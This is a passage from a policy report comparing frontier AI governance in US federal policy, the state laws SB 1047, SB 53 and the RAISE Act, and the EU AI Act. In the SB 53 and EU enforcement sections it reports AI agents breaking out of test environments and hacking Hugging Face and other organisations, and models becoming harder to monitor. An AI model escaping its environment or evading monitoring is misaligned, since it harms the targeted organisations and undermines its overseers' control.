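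Although the testing scheme is voluntary, an older law lets the government compel companies. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, because of fears that hostile users could get around its safeguards. Officials can use these quite drastic powers without asking Congress.

Soon after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies put the new process in place. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible. The letter praised CAISI for exposing weaknesses in Chinese models and also supported the NSA's role. CAISI has no statute and so needs this kind of support, which came from Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican like the president.

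### From "hoax" to task force

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. The name followed an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

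Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Trump did not say what powers it would have, and *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) found no specific actions or oversight in the announcement.

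Company leaders were the clearest immediate influence. Trump had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Other pressures had been building for months. AI agents had broken into government systems, Americans were growing more worried about AI, and congressional elections were a month away. Nobody has shown which of these influenced Trump most. Bessent is a strong candidate for the adviser who kept the issue on the agenda, because he is the only official with a leading part in both the June order and the task force, and he also manages talks on AI with Beijing.

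Trump had come to accept that AI could be dangerous enough to need an organised response, but he had not accepted binding rules. In his announcement, he described AI as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, said the United States had to lead in it, and promised only in general terms to protect American lives. In early November he told Reuters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

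### Bills to put CAISI into law

Members of both parties have tried to give CAISI the statute it lacks. In February 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk reported that an earlier version cleared a Senate committee in 2024 but went no further. One of the four, Todd Young, was among the senators who hosted a funded fellow in 2023.

The House moved faster, and its Science Committee sent the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), written by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, to the full House in June by 29 votes to none. The bill would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026). Congress would still have to approve the money each year, because an authorisation only permits spending. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, wanted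 a higher figure. A broader draft that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

A unanimous committee vote shows that CAISI faces little opposition in Congress, but many bills with broad support never get a floor vote. Bills that have not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. In November ethanelasky still thought a bipartisan AI safety law was more likely in the next session, and listed proposals on incident reporting, risk management and an AI "kill switch", along with one that would override state laws. Politico had reported in September that talks on a Senate frontier AI bill were facing an impasse.

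### Pressure from outside

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with warning signs listed in the bill, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Its sponsors are members of Congress, but they had no prospect of winning over the White House and took their case to the public, so the bill is closer to outside initiation than to inside access. It has not become law. In November, according to Reason magazine, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders was still calling for the full ban in early December.

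On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity, which helped the companies gain a hearing in Washington in 2023. In early December the case was still too new for a ruling on its merits. Even if they win, the court order would cover only those five companies, with no agency to enforce it on anyone else.

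### The durability test

| Question | Biden's 2023 order | CAISI | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential order | Decision of the Commerce Department | Presidential announcement |
| Powers to compel | Reporting duties for developers | None | None named at launch |
| Own budget | None | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2026, plus a loan | None named at launch |
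| Change of leadership | Fell on the next president's first day | Survived under a new name | Not yet tested |
| Work on the original risk | Covered misuse and loss of control | Tests for misuse; loss of control is off its list of priorities | Unclear |

Biden's order was easy to revoke because it was closely associated with one president and had no statute behind it. The Super Intelligence Force shares both weaknesses and lacks the order's legal powers. Its members include the vice president and the Treasury secretary, who could protect it while Trump is in office. A successor from the other party would inherit a force with no specialist staff and no companies that rely on it, unless it gains them first.

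CAISI is in a better position but depends on the people who run the Commerce Department and the White House, who removed one director within days and stopped its publications. A statute would make CAISI harder to close. It could also make the change of mission permanent, because the committee's bill establishes the centre to ensure American leadership in AI. A later government that wanted CAISI to resume work on loss of control might then need Congress's agreement, whereas today a new instruction from the commerce secretary would be enough.

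## United States: frontier AI laws in the states

While Congress debated whether to write CAISI into law, three states passed laws on frontier AI. California was first, in September 2025, and New York followed that December. Illinois's law takes effect in 2027. The state laws can be compared with the federal orders because both cover the same companies and respond to the same news.

### California's first attempt

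In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the stricter forerunner of SB 53. Three campaign groups sponsored the bill, and sponsors in California usually help to write a bill and lobby for it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security California Action, which presented the bill as a check on the power of large technology companies.

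The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill as it stood that June. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance from 2028. Wiener softened some provisions before the final vote.

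The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, but industry associations opposed the bill throughout. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called it "fundamentally flawed" and argued for a national approach to avoid fragmented rules. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened.

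Ng's objection was weak when applied to most start-ups' own models, because few start-ups could spend $100 million on training. Start-ups that build on a large company's freely released model had more reason to worry, because that company might have stopped releasing models to avoid the new duties. The argument for national rules was reasonable in 2024, but more than two years later Congress has not passed any.

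Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on evidence and could change with the technology. He also thought a law aimed only at the largest models could create a false sense of security. A poll for one of the sponsors had found that 77 per cent of Californians supported mandatory safety tests, but few of them were likely to punish a governor over a veto.

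### The expert report and SB 53

The same month, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group circulated a draft in March 2025, took comments from reviewers including Yoshua Bengio, and finished in June. Under its "trust but verify" approach, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence, and public bodies get the means to check their claims (Ziosi, 2026). The aim is to collect evidence now to inform later laws.

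The group endorsed no bill, but Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July he expanded it to cover transparency at the largest AI companies, citing the group's recommendations. Having a proposal ready was an advantage, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), amendments then narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025) describes the remaining safeguards as much weaker than advertised. The final text protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

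The duties that survived still go beyond anything in federal law. A large developer must follow its published plan for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. These summaries matter for loss of control because a dangerous system could cause harm before anyone sells it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

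SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow plans they wrote themselves. A developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This publication requirement is a real constraint only if journalists, investors or legislators read the justification.

### New York's version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after negotiating changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53.

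| | SB 1047, June 2024 text | SB 53 | RAISE Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of a model's development cost, excluding labour; 30 per cent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
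| Body in charge | A new board and division | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $10 million or more for a newly trained model that cost over $100 million. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

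### Outside initiation or inside access?

Both routes contributed to California's law. Campaign groups without official positions helped raise the issue in the legislature, but they worked through a senator who was already an ally and concentrated on persuading legislators. The governor's experts, who were insiders, then shaped what the state would accept. Industry also had access, and used it to get audits removed and penalties reduced. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by technology companies.

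The sponsors widened their support, as Cobb, Ross and Ross would expect of outsiders. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists nearly 50 supporting organisations, including the state's labour federation, children's advocates and the University of California. These allies did not take over the issue, and the bill stayed focused on catastrophic risk. This may be because the expert report had already set the terms of the debate, and because child-safety groups had their own bills and so had less need to use this one.

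Anthropic also supported SB 53, whereas it had given SB 1047 only qualified approval. A large developer that already publishes safety plans loses little under the law, and its rivals must now publish them too. Few people know how to carry out such a law. According to the author notes in *Trust but Verify*, by November 2026 Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic, another contributor had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and two had gone to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The moves gave the state expertise it needed, but they could expose it to the same suspicions that the funded fellows faced in Washington.

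### Why early bills were bipartisan

SB 1047's near-unanimous Senate vote was not unusual for an early AI bill. Jacobson and colleagues used a survey and case studies to examine why such bills attracted both parties. In December 2021, after the email experiment on legislative offices, they invited all 7,355 state legislators to answer questions about AI. Only 129 legislators responded, about 2 per cent of those invited, and they came from 44 states, not including California. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of all legislators.

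The two parties agreed on general questions but divided over how to act. Of those who answered, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (70 per cent) were concerned about social and ethical risks. But 67 per cent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. With so few responses, differences of a few points mean little, but a gap of 29 points is harder to dismiss.

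The four case studies cover laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022:

- In Idaho (2019), a bill on software that judges whether defendants should stay in jail before trial first required proof that the software was free of bias. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and kept the one for transparency, and the bill passed with support from both parties.
- In Illinois (2019 and 2021), both parties backed a law that made employers tell candidates when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required certain employers to report applicants' race.
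- In Colorado (2021), a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups. It passed on a party-line vote.
- In Colorado (2022), limits on facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics testified for the bill, while only two witnesses, both from the industry, opposed it.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four triggers of party division. The first is how people define the problem, since legislators divided over racial bias but not over secrecy about software. The second is the policy tool, because reporting duties and penalties lose Republican votes that a simple notice keeps. The third is partisan witnesses, and the fourth is placing AI in a field where the parties already disagree, such as policing. Policy entrepreneurs can avoid some of these triggers by attaching a bill to a less divided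 field, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping". Businesses can also push for regulation when AI threatens their income, as the bail industry did over the software in Idaho.

These cases are not direct evidence about catastrophic risk, and the researchers studied only laws that passed, so they could not see bills that partisanship killed. They also saw early agreement as partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted a weak law as a first step and Republicans accepted it to avoid a stronger one. SB 53 fits that description well. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the transparency rules in July. The Assembly passed the final version 45 to 7.

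### The federal challenge

Before SB 53 became law, Republicans in Washington tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That autumn Republicans tried to put similar language into the annual defence bill, which also failed (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Opposition to the idea was weaker than the Senate vote suggests, because many senators objected to a moratorium with no federal rules to replace the state ones and would have accepted a different deal.

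Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Leicht (2026) reported in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that experts doubted the legality of parts of the order and that even its supporters saw it as a stopgap until Congress acted.

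The order's main argument was that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, especially start-ups. This is less convincing for frontier AI than for AI in general. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that California, New York and Illinois, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, were converging on published safety plans. A company that complies with one such law has done much of the work for the others. But deadlines and definitions still differ, and each new state adds another regulator.

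As of early December 2026, no court was publicly known to have ruled on the validity of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Opponents have two main constitutional arguments. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the first argument, that laws like these burden business across the country far more than they benefit the state that passes them. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork even though most of the farms they affected were in other states. The second argument is that a state may not force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted that argument against a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated content. This argument may be the greater threat to SB 53, which also compels publication, although it is easier to defend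 requiring companies to publish facts about product safety than opinions about which posts are hateful.

Congress has moved closer to a bargain but has not reached one. A June 2026 draft bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would in return have required audits of the leading developers twice a year, which is more than SB 53 requires. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

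Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could set a federal standard. Congress might replace the state laws with stronger duties, or give them up in exchange for something popular but unrelated to catastrophic risk. Leicht had predicted a short window for a deal after the midterms, before presidential primaries made compromise unattractive.

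### Money in elections

The dispute over state laws also moved into campaign finance. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and later said it had raised $125 million that year. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026. On the other side, two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. It aimed to raise about $50 million, and Anthropic gave Public First's network $20 million in February 2026. These figures date from before most of the campaigning.

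The safety side's largest known donor was therefore an AI company, so the contest was partly between competing developers. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first prominent target when he ran for Congress. Leicht thought the attack gave Bores free publicity, but warned that a win or loss in such a crowded primary would reveal little about voters' views on AI. The national result is also hard to interpret, because AI was rarely the leading campaign issue. The money may have mattered more as a warning to legislators considering similar bills.

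### The durability test

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute, in force since 1 January 2026 | Statute, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Powers to compel | Civil penalties, which only the attorney general can seek | Civil penalties; the new office can impose some itself |
| Own budget | None in the law | Fees on large developers |
| Change of leadership | First new governor due in January 2027 | Not yet tested |
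| Work on the original risk | Yes, with a high threshold for incidents | Yes |

New York has built the more durable institution. The EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new office, DIGIT, that registers developers and receives incident reports, and a separate enforcement unit under the attorney general, Letitia James. Large developers must pay for the oversight, so the office does not depend entirely on the state's general budget. DIGIT is still very small and has had nothing to enforce yet. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that it gained its first full-time employee only in September.

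California gave the work of carrying out SB 53 to existing bodies. The state's Department of Justice estimated that enforcement would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators it could not absorb the cost. A future governor could weaken the law without repealing it by not funding those staff.

No penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026, but little information about incidents is public. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services has to produce anonymised summaries only from January 2027. In one case that did become public, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic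 harm. The exception, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, also requires evidence of materially greater catastrophic risk. The hack might have qualified under the June text of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which counted some autonomous behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Wiener argued after the hack that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

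This bears out part of the prediction for outside initiation, that opponents would weaken such institutions more easily than abolish them. Most of the weakening happened before the law passed, though, and the next changes may strengthen the rules. On 7 December 2026 state senator Josh Becker and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit the computing resources developers can use and add transparency duties (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A limit on computing is a much stricter policy tool than a published plan, and the reasoning of Jacobson and colleagues suggests it is more likely to divide the parties.

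## European Union: how general-purpose AI models entered the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more control over developers than SB 53 does. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate a frontier model, demand changes to it and take it off the market. Yet the Commission's original proposal in April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. Member governments and the European Parliament added them over the next two and a half years, while companies and campaigners lobbied both.

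The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament each adopt a version. The three institutions then settle a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. A different government chairs the Council every six months and drafts its compromises.

### A law built around intended uses

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software that ranked job applicants was high-risk and would have had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would have faced almost none. A model such as GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020, could do either job, so it fitted no category. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that pointed out this gap when it responded to the Commission's consultation in August 2021. The treatment of general-purpose AI then changed in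 almost every new version of the Act.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft for the Council | Exempt; whoever gives the system a regulated use takes on the duties |
| May 2022 | French draft for the Council | Must meet some high-risk requirements if it could have high-risk uses |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | The same, but a later Commission act would work out how; developers could opt out by forbidding high-risk uses |
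| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on every developer, whatever the use |
| November 2023 | French, German and Italian paper | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Light duties for all, heavier ones for models with systemic risk |

The first official text on the subject therefore protected developers, as companies had asked. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although others could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google also wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that used their models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

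The companies had a point, since a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. But a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on GPT-3 cannot inspect the training data or change how the model behaves, so it could not meet requirements that depend on either. Neither arrangement dealt directly with catastrophic risk. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whatever its developer or business customers intend.

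### ChatGPT and Parliament's version

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's position on the AI Act. Parliament had not yet settled its position. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were steering the law through Parliament. Their first draft, in April 2022, had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose AI models.

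In April 2023 the two of them and ten colleagues published a reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. They found some of its statements alarmist but agreed with its central message, promised rules for very powerful AI, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a summit. Researchers who disliked talk of extinction, and who were arguing elsewhere with those worried about it, also wanted the Act to cover these models. The same month, the AI Now Institute, a New York research group focused on present harms, published a statement by more than 50 experts against exempting general-purpose AI from the Act.

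Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text would have required every developer of a "foundation model" to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test the model with the help of independent experts, and register it in an EU database. Sam Altman had said in May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. At the end of June, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus warned that the text would damage Europe's competitiveness.

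### The dispute of November 2023

By late October negotiators had largely agreed on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for the most powerful. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper about a week later, they argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself to codes of conduct. All three had signed the Bletchley declaration on AI's potential for catastrophic harm at the start of the month.

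Two young companies, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, hoped to compete with the American laboratories and feared the cost of the rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, and he lobbied against the rules. He too had inside access, but he used it to seek a weaker law. Supporters of the rules gained an argument on 17 November, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Benifei took the upheaval as proof that Europe could not rely on voluntary promises by company leaders.

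Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after three days of talks. Parliament kept binding duties for general-purpose models, but the heavier ones apply only to models with "systemic risk". Companies would help draw up a code of practice setting out the details. The Commission estimated at the time that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded the threshold for systemic risk, so the heavier duties did not yet apply to European developers. President Macron still complained that Europe was regulating technology it might never produce.

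### How the systemic-risk rules work

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The effect must also be one that can spread widely through products built on the model. This definition is broader than catastrophic AI risk, but the risks named in the Act's preamble include loss of control, models that copy themselves, and models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

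The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Models with systemic risk come under heavier duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. This discretion matters because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

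Developers of these models have four duties on top of those for all general-purpose models:

- to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks;
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- to protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The code of practice turns these duties into procedures. The Commission appointed independent experts, among them Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand people took part. The drafters finished in July 2025, more than two months late. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that large developers had better access to them than civil society did. Even so, the safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer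 must decide in advance how much risk it would accept, test the model against that limit, and report the results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A developer that refuses to sign the code of practice must still meet the duties in another way. Signing gives less legal protection than a developer might expect, because only official technical standards create a presumption that a company complies, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for models.

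The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which it set up in early 2024 inside its digital department. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's powers over model developers took effect a year later. It can now demand documents and access to models, evaluate the models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out these powers article by article.

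### Campaigners, insiders or ChatGPT?

Campaigners can claim some credit for the result. The Future of Life Institute pointed out the gap three months before any Council text mentioned general-purpose AI, and the final law covers loss of control, the institute's main concern. But the Slovenian draft exempted the systems the institute wanted covered. The institute worked on the Act mostly through submissions and meetings, and made little attempt to rouse the European public. The open letter of March 2023 came closest to outside initiation, but by then the Council and Parliament had both been working on the subject for more than a year.

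Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that opposes corporate influence, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with industry. Companies also accounted for about two thirds of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament declared that year. These counts measure access and are weak evidence of influence. The Act still imposed binding duties on industry, though on far fewer models than Parliament had wanted. The records also omit companies' lobbying of ministers in Paris and Berlin, which probably mattered most in November 2023.

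The case for insider influence is stronger, because officials and a few members of Parliament wrote every version. Tudorache had chaired a special committee on AI before ChatGPT existed. Inside access explains why general-purpose AI was in the draft law by late 2022, but not why the duties became so much stricter over the next six months, when the same members, officials and lobbyists were involved.

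ChatGPT probably explains much of the difference between Parliament's position and the Council's. It acted as a focusing event, though it was a popular product and not a disaster, because it made the technology familiar to every legislator at once. Parliament tends to be tougher on technology companies than the Council, so the two positions would have differed somewhat anyway. But the Council changed its position too. By October 2023 most governments accepted direct duties on the most powerful models, which they had postponed ten months before. The existing bill mattered as much as the publicity. In Kingdon's terms, the EU's policy window opened when a proposal was already under negotiation. Britain and the United States reacted to the same product with voluntary testing and an executive order, because neither had a broad AI law in progress that it could amend.

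The route is therefore best classified as inside access. Campaigners worked alongside the insiders, and ChatGPT allowed both groups to ask for more. Trilogues have no public minutes, so it remains uncertain how much credit each group deserves.

### What the digital omnibus changed

Pressure to weaken the Act grew as its obligations drew nearer. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Trump administration opposed the EU's digital rules and threatened tariffs over them. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose advice on competitiveness was influential in Brussels, called for a pause on the next rules for high-risk systems.

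The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 by proposing to amend the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The bodies writing the standards had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard did not appear until October 2026.

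The omnibus did not amend the articles that classify models and set their developers' duties, including those for systemic risk, and the compliance guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that these articles still apply. It did remove the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by formal act. The Commission must instead publish its assessment of whether the code is adequate.

The amendments also expanded the AI Office's role. It now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems it can impose penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues.

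The systemic-risk duties probably escaped delay for several reasons. They had applied since August 2025, so delaying them would have meant withdrawing duties already in force. The code of practice took the place of the missing standards. The duties also fall on a handful of mostly American companies, whereas the high-risk rules affect a great many European ones, and Pierson's account of the American laws of the 1970s suggests that rules covering many industries at once provoke the widest opposition. Anthropic's release of Mythos in April 2026, during the negotiations, made it awkward to relax the rules on frontier models.

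*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. The legal scholar Raposo, who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes to the AI Act were more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. If Raposo is right, the fight over the high-risk rules will return before December 2027 and could reopen the rest of the Act.

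### Enforcement since August 2026

The new powers took effect days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their heavier duties. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

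On 11 September a Commission spokesperson took a firmer tone, reminding developers that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October the office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

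Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced any fine or recall under the systemic-risk rules.

The Act may not apply to either company's incidents, because they happened during tests and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but legal experts have questioned this. On a narrow reading, the Act would not cover risks from internal use, which SB 53 does cover, though with much smaller penalties.

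### The durability test

The systemic-risk rules have a strong legal basis. They are part of an EU regulation, which binds all 27 member states directly. Changing it takes a proposal from the Commission, a majority in Parliament and the agreement of at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the population. This is difficult but possible, as the omnibus became law less than eight months after the Commission proposed it. A Commission decision created the AI Office, so a future Commission could reorganise it but would still have to enforce the Act.

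The Commission has stronger powers to compel than any other institution described so far, though it has used only the mildest of them. Funding is a weaker point. The omnibus added a promise of "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so the amount still depends on the Commission's budget. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people, and the New York Times later put the AI safety staff at about 40. Britain's institute has more than twice as many technical staff.

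The rules have survived only a partial change of leadership. After the European elections of June 2024, Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had promoted the Act, resigned, and Henna Virkkunen took over AI policy. Ursula von der Leyen remained president of the Commission, so no successor opposed to the rules has yet had the chance to undo them.

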